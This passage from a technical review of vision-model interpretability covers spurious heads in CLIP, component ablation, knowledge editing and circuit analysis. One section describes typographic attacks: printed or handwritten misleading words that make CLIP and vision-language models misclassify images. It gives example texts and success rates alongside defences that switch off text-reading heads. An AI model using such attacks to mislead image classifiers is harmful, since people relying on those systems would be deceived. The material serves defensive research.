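Yeo and colleagues had CLIP name the background instead of the bird. Ablating the heads that contributed most to this task lowered accuracy much more than ablating LTC's spurious heads did. They conclude that the spurious heads encode an association between background and bird.

Someone looking for location heads by their labels would probably miss the spurious head in ViT-L. It is head 14 of layer 23, with texts such as "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds", while the main background head is head 2 of layer 22, with texts such as "Urban park greenery". The evidence that the spurious head encodes an association between bird and background is indirect. Ablating the spurious heads had little effect when CLIP had to name both the bird and the background, but this could also happen if other heads carry the same information.

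For gender, the two kinds of head were the same. Gender may be harder to separate than background because it is visible in the person whose occupation CLIP has to name, whereas the background surrounds the bird. Even a well-chosen head may also carry useful information. Madasu and colleagues report that CLIP's most informative heads both improve its performance and amplify its biases.

Choosing heads by what they attend to is even less reliable. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head in an ImageNet-trained vision transformer that attended to text in the corner of chest X-rays in 123 of 200 images. Filling in the corner with realistic tissue moved some of the head's attention to the lungs. They then ablated the corresponding head in a classifier trained on X-rays. Predictions changed about as often for images where the head had attended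 to the corner (4.9%) as for the others (5.2%). When they ablated three such heads, predictions changed for 9.8% and 11.7% of the images, respectively.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that other components must carry the same information, but the classifier might not use the text at all, and their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Changing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. Even after Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned every layer, the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

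### Comparison with methods that retrain

Training even a small classifier on CLIP's output usually helps more than editing heads. Yeo and colleagues compared several methods that leave CLIP unchanged. An ordinary classifier learns from the Waterbirds training images as they are. JTT ("just train twice") gives much more weight to the images that a model is likely to get wrong. A contrastive adapter learns to bring images of the same class closer together. The table again lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

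| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC without training | 73.3 / 74.6 | 74.6 / 84.1 | 71.3 / 74.9 |
| Ordinary classifier | 35.2 / 78.5 | 62.5 / 86.3 | 56.2 / 85.2 |
| JTT | 72.3 / 87.2 | 81.6 / 90.9 | 85.7 / 91.4 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.2 / 86.9 | 83.7 / 89.3 | 87.5 / 91.3 |
| JTT with LTC | 86.4 / 91.2 | 89.6 / 92.6 | 89.1 / 92.8 |

Ordinary training can make the problem worse, because a model can do well on the training images by relying on the background. Methods designed to prevent this achieve worst-group accuracy 7 to 16 points higher than LTC's on the two larger models. Retraining an entire network can achieve similar results without CLIP. For example, *Let Samples Speak* (2025) raised the worst-group accuracy of a small vision transformer from 67.13% to 89.09%.

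Head edits are therefore most useful when there are too few labelled images to train on, or when combined with training. Adding LTC to JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 14.1 points on ViT-B, 8.0 on ViT-L and 3.4 on ViT-H, and also raised average accuracy.

Such edits may not need to target heads. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) removes background concepts from CLIP's whole image vector and reports a gain of 22.6% in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, similar to LTC's 21 to 30 points. Roboshot and Ortho-Cali also edit whole vectors and did worse than LTC, but they differ from LTC in how they choose what to remove, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of editing heads. Editing smaller components isn't necessarily better either. When Joseph and colleagues removed sparse-autoencoder features from a smaller CLIP model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by only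 about two points unless they accepted losses in other groups.

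## Switching off heads that read text in images

A background misleads CLIP only when the subject is somewhere unusual, but anyone can mislead it by writing the wrong word on a piece of paper and putting it in the picture. Researchers have defended CLIP against this by switching off the attention heads that carry information about written text into the image representation. This prevents many of the errors but also makes the model worse at reading.

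### Typographic attacks

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues put wrong labels on everyday objects and found that CLIP often classified the object as the thing named on the label. They called this a typographic attack. It requires no access to the model and, as OpenAI noted, can be done with pen and paper.

To measure how often such attacks succeed, they printed a text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if the intended class became CLIP's top answer. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

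| Printed text | Intended class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Three of the four texts don't contain the class name. Goh and colleagues found those three by looking for neurons that respond both to an object and to related words, so in this case neuron labels led them to a weakness in the model.

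CLIP has this weakness because it learns by matching photographs to captions. Reading a shop sign can help it find the right caption, and nothing in training requires it to distinguish the word "pizza" from an actual pizza. In one example, CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. When "pizza" was printed on the photograph eight times, the top answer was "pizza", at 83.7%.

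### Where text reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the layers where written text enters the image representation. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer of five OpenCLIP models, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and one to predict the printed word.

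The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the layers, improved abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in every model. Both probes generally improved after attention blocks and got worse after MLP blocks. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information, but the MLPs could also be rewriting it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Only attention can move information about the text to the class token, which justifies searching only among the heads.

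### Choosing which heads to switch off

Hufe and colleagues rank the heads by how much of their attention goes to text. They took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words at the bottom, so that they knew which patches contained them. With $\alpha_i$ as the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, and token 0 as the class token itself, the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

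$$T_{l,h} = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}{\sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i^{l,h}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over the photographs. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the class token, 30% to the text and 10% to the rest of the picture adds 0.75 to its score for that photograph. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of them were in the second half of the model, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

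A greedy search then decides which of the high-scoring heads to remove:

1. Take the highest-scoring head that the search hasn't yet tried. Switch it off together with the heads already selected, by setting what they write to the class token to zero. The patch tokens keep their usual updates.
2. If accuracy on pictures with misleading text doesn't rise, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
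3. If accuracy on ordinary pictures is now at least one percentage point below that of the unaltered model, stop without adding the head. Otherwise add it and return to step 1.

The table shows the number of heads removed and the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two accuracy columns are for ImageNet-100 with and without added text. The other three are for photographs of objects with misleading sticky notes.

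| Model | Heads removed | Added text | No added text | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | +19.90 | +0.64 | +12.00 | +31.11 | +14.55 |
| ViT-L | 29 | +20.32 | −0.24 | +16.60 | +10.00 | +14.55 |
| ViT-H | 24 | +21.26 | −0.34 | +15.20 | +26.67 | +21.82 |
| ViT-G | 29 | +22.06 | −0.66 | +12.00 | +9.44 | +16.36 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | +16.74 | −0.34 | +11.90 | +20.00 | +21.82 |

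On ImageNet-100, the edit recovers 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. The gains on sticky notes matter more, because the search used only printed text. They are also less precise, because the Materzyńska set has 180 pictures and PAINT has 110. The 14.55-point gain on PAINT amounts to 16 pictures. The one-point limit on lost accuracy applies only to ImageNet-100. On other ordinary pictures, ViT-L lost 1.74 points at recognising types of aircraft and 1.17 at recognising food.

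Hufe and colleagues report that the selected heads make up at most 10.1% of a model. That figure is for ViT-L and assumes 288 heads, or 12 per layer. ViT-L/14 has 16 per layer, or 384 in total, so the 29 selected heads are 7.6% of the model. The share could be higher if the search covered only 288 heads and missed the other quarter.

They also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a medical model built on ViT-L that classifies skin lesions. On one melanoma set, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, which has seven diagnoses, misleading text lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and the edit raised it only to 24.4%. Without misleading text, the edit changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +4.5 points on the four sets tested.

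### Turning the heads up and down

Removing a head shows only what happens without it. Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the selected heads take from the picture. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value $s$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to fill the remainder:

$$\alpha_0 \rightarrow s, \qquad \alpha_i \rightarrow (1-s)\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j \geq 1}\alpha_j} \quad \text{for } i \geq 1$$

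Suppose a head gives 0.6 to the class token, 0.3 to a patch with text and 0.1 to a patch without. With $s = 0.4$, the class token gets 0.4 and the two patches get 0.45 and 0.15. With $s = 1$, the patches get nothing, and the head can only copy what the class token contains. Raising $s$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Because the attacks changed in both directions, the effect is unlikely to be just a result of damaging the model. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, which contradicts the equation.

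The attention of these heads may also explain why removing them hurts performance so little on ordinary pictures. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6, attends more to the patches when a picture contains added text. Its total attention to the patches distinguishes pictures with and without added text with an AUC of 0.887. Some ordinary pictures also drew strong attention, and these turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. When there is no text, the head attends more to the class token and so takes less information from the patches.

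### Finding the heads without labelled attacks

The greedy search needs labelled pictures to measure accuracy, and it ranks heads by attention alone. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* criticises this ranking because a head can attend to text without passing on what the text says. It proposes two scores based on sparse features learned separately for each head in the last fifth of the layers.

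The first, the clarity score, is the average pairwise similarity, in CLIP's space, of the images that activate a feature most. A feature for mallards activates on images that look alike, while a feature for text may activate on a book cover, a bottle and a street sign. A head whose features have low scores on average is therefore likely to be a text head. The method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. It doesn't need class labels or added text.

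The second score, text attribution, measures which patches support a feature. Let $g_j$ be how strongly the value vector of token $j$ points along the feature, and $b = \sum_j \alpha_j g_j$ the head's total output along it. The effect of slightly raising the attention score of token $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j\,(g_j - b)$$

where $s_j$ is that attention score before the softmax. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a text patch with $g = 0$ and 0.2 to a dog patch with $g = 2$. Then $b = 0.4$, and the effects are $0.8 \times (0 - 0.4) = -0.32$ for the text and $0.2 \times (2 - 0.4) = 0.32$ for the dog. By attention, this looks like a text head, but for this feature the text only takes attention away from the dog. The method keeps the positive effects and calculates what share of them falls on text, after averaging over the patches with text and over those without.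 It needs pictures with added text but no class labels, except for a small labelled set to choose the threshold.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivative with random directions instead of learned features. The label-free paper's tests suggest that this simplification loses little. They compared rankings of heads with how much accuracy recovered when each head was switched off alone. In ViT-B, a ranking based directly on gradients, without learned features, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the recovery, compared with 0.57 for text attribution. Only the clarity score, at 0.71, clearly benefited from separate features for each head. The tests left out the attention score used in *Dyslexify*, so they don't show directly that attention ranks heads worse.

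### How the two approaches compare

The label-free method switches off the selected heads by setting $s = 1$. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five models. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet pictures to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards, watermarks and similar text.

| Method | No attack | RTA-100 | Materzyńska set | PAINT | Edited scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
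| Unaltered CLIP | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because the methods seem to have been tested on different selections of pictures. On the Materzyńska set, the label-free method's scores for single models are all multiples of 1/160, while those from the same paper's rerun of Dyslexify are multiples of 1/180. On PAINT, the scores are multiples of 1/110 for the label-free method and 1/103 for Dyslexify.

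It is safer to compare each method's average gain over the unaltered models in its own paper. The label-free method is clearly better only on the Materzyńska set, where the gain is 37 points with the clarity score and 30 with text attribution, against 19 with Dyslexify. The gains are close on RTA-100 (15 and 16 against 14) and PAINT (16 and 17 against 18). On ViT-L, the rerun of Dyslexify beats both scores on every attack set except Materzyńska's.

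The label-free paper has the better controls. For each model, it switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by the clarity score. On average, switching off these random sets changed accuracy on attacked pictures by between −5.1 and +7.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 4 to 12 points. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This was better than the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

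The two methods must select different sets of heads in ViT-B, because Dyslexify's highest-scoring head is in layer 6, which the label-free method doesn't search. Yet they protect ViT-B about equally well. Information about the text probably passes through several heads before it reaches the output, so switching off heads in different layers has a similar effect.

It would be more accurate to say that these heads respond to script than that they read, because they also respond to scrambled letters. Scrambled letters gave almost the same text-attribution ranking of the heads as real words in ViT-B (rank correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H (0.79).

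### Defences that train or edit the picture

Earlier defences against typographic attacks require training. Materzyńska and colleagues learned a transformation of CLIP's output. According to Joseph and colleagues, whose own defence removes sparse-autoencoder features, the method behind the PAINT set fine-tunes CLIP on artificial attacks and interpolates between the new weights and the old ones. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains only a token added to the prompt and leaves CLIP unchanged.

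Hufe and colleagues found that, on ViT-L, Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% to 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% to 71.8%), but lower on the Materzyńska set (60.6% to 82.8%). Dyslexify uses a greedy search instead of training. The search took about one hour on ViT-B, compared with four for training the prefix, but both took about six and a half hours on ViT-L.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which ran a text detector on each picture and blurred whatever it found. On ImageNet-100 with printed text added, this scored between 1.7 and 10.8 points higher than Dyslexify's head edits. It changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. However, the detector has to run on every picture, whereas the head edit adds no work once the search is done. They didn't report how well blurring worked on pictures with sticky notes, where handwriting might be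 harder to detect.

### The cost to reading

Switching off these heads also makes CLIP worse at reading useful text. Hufe and colleagues measured this with IIIT5K, a set of pictures of words, by having CLIP choose the right word from a short list. Dyslexify lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% on ViT-B and from 65.8% to 35.5% on ViT-L. ViT-H lost the least, falling from 63.5% to 51.3%. They recommend the edited models only where resisting attacks matters more than reading text. That would rule out, for example, a content filter that has to recognise abusive captions.

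The label-free paper didn't measure the loss. It offers a version that switches off a head only when the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free pictures. Averaged over the five models, this reduces the drop in performance on ordinary pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points with the clarity score. This version probably doesn't preserve reading, because useful text would trigger the switch just as an attack does. A user can restore the heads for tasks that require reading, but that doesn't help when one picture contains both useful and misleading text.

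### Attacks on models that generate text

Dyslexify protects only the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, which still carry information about the text. The label-free paper therefore set the selected heads' output to zero at every token in the image encoders of three families of generative models. The effect was small. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, misleading text lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3 12B from 94.6% to 49.9% in the easiest condition, and the edit raised it only to 52.3%. In a separate run, zeroing a random set of heads worked about as well in the easy and medium conditions and worse only in the hardest. Qwen3-VL 8B gained about two points, and the InternVL3.5 models hardly changed. Liu and colleagues, however, report substantial gains on the same benchmark with their version of the method.

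For models whose internals are inaccessible, *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) edits the image instead. It finds text that could affect the answer, makes two versions of the image with that text replaced by different unrelated text, and checks whether the model gives the same answer to both. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%.

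## How much of a model's behaviour component explanations account for

Switching off a few heads makes CLIP harder to fool with written words, although nobody knows what most of its other heads do. Explaining a whole model is a much larger task, because the explanation would have to cover most of the output, predict the results of untried interventions, and hold for inputs unlike those used to find it.

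Component labels do best on coverage. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of CLIP's late attention heads with projections onto texts, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet, though almost any 60 texts per head would have preserved most of those outputs. Component labels often do badly on the harder tests of predicting new interventions and handling new inputs.

### Selective components that hardly matter

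It is natural to assume that a neuron which fires for only one class is important for recognising that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

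They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images changed. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the change in loss. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

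Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for properties such as colour. They also removed units one at a time, which reveals little if several units do the same job. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units in 2018 but found that selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many units together. Ukita found that removing units selective for a visual property, orientation, did more harm than removing less selective ones.

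Removing units from a trained network also can't show whether the network needed selective units to learn. To study this, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a loss term that raises or lowers selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. Less selective networks coped better with natural corruptions of the input, while more selective networks were more resistant to adversarial attacks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that suppressing selectivity in the first epochs impairs learning. Selective units may therefore help a network learn but matter less once it is trained.

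The attention head that best encodes a property may not be the one that most affects the model's predictions of it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) trained probes on the 12 heads of one block to predict eight quantities, including redshift, which indicates how far away a galaxy is. Head 1 gave the best probe for redshift and six other quantities, but removing any one of six other heads harmed the model's redshift predictions more. Removing head 3 did the most harm, although its redshift probe ranked sixth.

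In CLIP, Madasu and colleagues found that the heads with the most consistent labels usually mattered more than random heads, with some clear exceptions. A consistent label is therefore a reason to test whether a head is important, but is not enough to conclude that it is.

### Heads that can replace each other

Suppose a model has two heads that detect written text, and a later layer needs a signal from only one of them. The model scores 1 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. Removing just one head doesn't change the score, so someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Self-repair, where later components make up for a missing one, produces the same pattern.

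The separate losses can also add up to more than the joint loss. If one head finds the car and another copies its colour, the model needs both. Removing either head lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the separate losses add up to 2, but removing both heads lowers the score by only 1. The separate effects don't predict the joint effect in either case.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed attention heads from vision-language models, both one at a time and together, and tested the models on questions where the picture conflicts with general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, it removed 21 heads that promote the answer from general knowledge. Of the answers that changed when it removed all 21 together, 85.5% didn't change when it removed any one of them alone. The figure was 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

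These figures don't necessarily mean that the heads interact. Suppose an answer leads by a margin of 3 and each of 21 heads adds 0.5 to that margin. Removing one head leaves a margin of 2.5, and removing seven reverses the answer, even though the heads' effects simply add together. The paper's measurements are partly consistent with this explanation, since removing single heads reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Researchers who record only whether the answer changes can mistake many small contributions for redundancy.

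*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) studies interactions directly by dividing the output of an image classifier, a ViT-B/16, into contributions from different paths through the network. The paths that pass through two heads contribute little in total because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so a small total can still involve a lot of computation.

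One way to detect redundancy is to remove many heads at random. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) did this 3,000 times in video transformers, removing 96 of the 384 heads each time, and defined a head's importance as the average loss of performance over the trials that removed it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed 75% of the heads at a time and found that removing more than half identifies smaller sets of heads that account for the same share of the model's behaviour.

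The two text heads show why the share of heads removed in each trial matters. Removing head A doesn't affect performance if head B is present, but lowers it by 1 if B is absent. If each trial removes 5% of the heads, B is usually present, and the average drop from removing A is only 0.05. If each trial removes 75%, the average drop is 0.75. Removing a large share therefore reveals redundancy, but the damaged model being studied is very different from the intact one.

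### Predicting the effect of many removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turned random removals into a test of prediction. They ask how well a simple formula can predict the output from a list of the removed components. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one image at a time:

1. Choose a random set of components, such as 5% of them, and set their weights to zero.
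2. Run the image through the damaged model and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
3. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components are present.

The resulting formula for the margin after removing a set $C'$ is

$$\hat{f}(C') = b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of component $i$ to this image's margin. The components were much smaller than attention heads. In a ResNet-50 they were 22,720 convolutional filters, and in a ViT-B/16 they were 82,944 rows of weight matrices. The regressions used 100,000 random sets for the ResNet-50 and 200,000 for the ViT.

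When each of the two text heads is removed half the time, the regression gives each head a weight of 0.5, with a constant of 0.25.

| Heads present | True score | COAR's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

COAR shows that both heads matter, which removing them one at a time would not show. But all its predictions are off by 0.25, because a sum can't represent "at least one of the two".

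To test the formula, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of filters and compared the predicted margins with the actual ones. For the ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters removed, COAR's correlation averaged 0.65. The best alternative, which removes one filter at a time and adds up the effects, reached 0.34. Squared, these correlations mean that COAR predicts about 42% of the variance in margins across random removals, and the alternative about 12%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters removed, the same share as in the sets used to fit the formula, and 0.68 with 15% removed.

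These results are both encouraging and sobering. A plain sum predicts a surprising amount about a network full of non-linear steps, but more than half of the variance in the ResNet-50 remains unpredicted, even for sets of the same kind as those used to fit the formula. The weak result for single removals is the more worrying one here, since much of the evidence for labelled components consists of removing them one at a time. (Single heads are far larger than single filters, so their separate effects may be more informative.)

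COAR also doesn't explain the model in the way labels are meant to. It fits a separate set of weights to each image, so a new image needs a new regression. A weight of 0.3 indicates that a filter supports the right answer, but not whether the filter responds to colour, shape or anything else a person could name.

### Finding information and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing which component holds a fact helps researchers choose where to change it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

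They located each fact by causal tracing. This adds noise to the subject of the sentence until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations at one place in the network. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one place raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect there would be 0.5.

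Hase and colleagues then used the editing method ROME to write a false fact into one MLP layer at a time. Across 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and editing success there was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. This is also a problem for localisation, because if an edit succeeds at nearly any layer, its success at one layer doesn't show that the fact was stored there. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the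 choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the desired behaviour. Using a successful edit as evidence for localization therefore requires random controls, like those Kadir and Sonntag used for steering heads.

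*MicroLens* (2026) shows that information can be readable in a place where changing it has no effect. In questions that require a language model to work out that Dallas is in Texas, "Texas" is readable at the word "Dallas" from layer 7. Swapping it there for another state redirects the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the swap does nothing after the layer where the information is transferred to later words. "Texas" is also readable at the last word of the prompt, but swapping it there after that layer almost never changes the answer. A probe would succeed both before and after the transfer, so it couldn't identify the right layer for an edit.

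Localisation is sometimes useful for editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with editing success across layers in the models LLaDA and Dream, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits also worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects.

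*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers of Gemma3 to edit. Layers chosen by causal tracing scored less than half a point higher than the last three layers on each of three basic measures. On finer-grained tests, they scored 4.1 points higher for whether the edit generalises but 2.4 points lower for whether it leaves other answers alone. Choosing layers separately for each input scored slightly higher still on the finer-grained generalisation test. The last three layers are an easy baseline, so a comparison with random or middle layers would better test whether tracing finds the best place to edit.

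### The same task in pictures and in text

A component's role may also depend on the input. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three generative vision-language models five tasks, each in a visual and a textual form. In one task, the models counted objects in either a picture or a list of words. The other tasks were arithmetic, finding an object's colour from its position, recalling facts about people and landmarks, and judging the mood of a scene.

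For each form of each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of heads and neurons that can do the task when the rest of the model is disrupted. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{none}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{none}}}$$

The logit difference, $LD$, is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to a different prompt. Faithfulness is calculated from $LD$ in the full model ($LD_{\text{full}}$), after replacing all activations outside the circuit with those from the other prompt ($LD_{\text{circuit}}$), and after replacing all activations ($LD_{\text{none}}$). If these are 5, 3 and −5, the faithfulness is $(3 - (-5))/(5 - (-5)) = 0.8$.

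Nikankin and colleagues selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, counting a component separately at each position in the prompt. Circuits this small account for most of a model's behaviour on a narrow task, but up to a fifth of the effect is missing, and they consist mostly of components that nobody has labelled.

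The two circuits for the same task overlapped by only 18% on average, on a scale where random circuits of the same size score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. The overlap was close to zero for the components that process the picture or the list, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% for those that produce the answer. So a head that helps count dots in a picture may play no part in counting words, and calling it a "counting head" would be too broad.

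When Nikankin and colleagues replaced the question-processing part of one circuit with the corresponding part of the other, the circuit worked about as well as before, even though the two parts shared few components. The parts that produce the answer were also interchangeable, but swapping the parts that process the picture or the list greatly reduced faithfulness. The successful swaps suggest that different sets of components can do the same job, so a circuit found by one search may be only one of several possible explanations.

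Nikankin and colleagues chose the circuit's components by estimating each one's importance from gradients, because intervening on every component separately would take too long. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked a simpler version of this method in two models that control robots. The estimates closely matched real interventions in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Nikankin and colleagues measured faithfulness with real interventions, so a poor estimate could affect which components they selected but not the accuracy of the circuit's faithfulness score.

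The vectors for image patches come to resemble those for the corresponding text only in later layers, too late to have much influence on the rest of the prompt. Copying the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictures and text, without any training.

### Components that recur in other models

An explanation is more useful if it applies to more than one model. Gentile and colleagues found heads with similar labels in several versions of CLIP, but similar labels don't show that two heads respond similarly to the same image. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares activations instead. It runs the same generated images through several vision models and pairs neurons from different models when each is among the other's five closest matches.

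In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version in which two neurons match only if each is the other's closest match. They paired image generators with OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and another family of image encoders, and compared activations at the same places in 50,000 generated images. Untrained networks had very few matches. When they shuffled the positions in one trained model, only 20 to 100 matches remained, so the recurring neurons aren't just a result of having many neurons to compare.

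The number of matched neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of neurons:

$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $c$ is a constant. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. Over that range, an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 means about four to seven times as many shared neurons. Their share of all neurons therefore falls to between a quarter and just under a half of what it was.

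Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of limited capacity. In the model, the $r$-th most useful feature has a value proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and giving a feature its own neuron uses part of a fixed budget. More features get their own neuron in a larger network, but their number grows only as $N^{1/\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Less useful features still share neurons, and different networks can mix them in different ways, which makes those neurons hard to match across networks.

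Matching shows that two neurons respond alike, but it doesn't show that their models use them in the same way. It also misses properties that one model represents in a single neuron and another spreads over several. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by learning one dictionary of features for several vision models together. These features don't have to coincide with neurons, and they don't need to be matched afterwards because they already share a common space.

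### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested the two most common methods of explaining single units on nine vision models, using human participants. Neither larger models nor larger datasets made the units easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. The gaps in today's explanations may therefore not shrink without better methods.

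Madasu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for CLIP, but they studied attention heads and used language models to label them. Dravid and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each of several hundred OpenCLIP neurons and asked whether each neuron's responses had a single coherent cause. In larger models, the proportion of neurons judged to have one was higher among the shared neurons and lower among the others.

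The average can then get worse even as the best neurons get better. In an invented case, 10% of a small model's neurons are shared, and 60% of those are coherent, compared with 30% of the rest. The overall rate is 33%. In a larger model, only 4% are shared, 80% of those are coherent, and so are 25% of the others, which gives an overall rate of 27%. A study that samples neurons at random would find that scale makes interpretation harder, while one that looks for the clearest examples would find the reverse. (Twenty top images can also make a polysemantic neuron look coherent, so the rates themselves are probably too high.)

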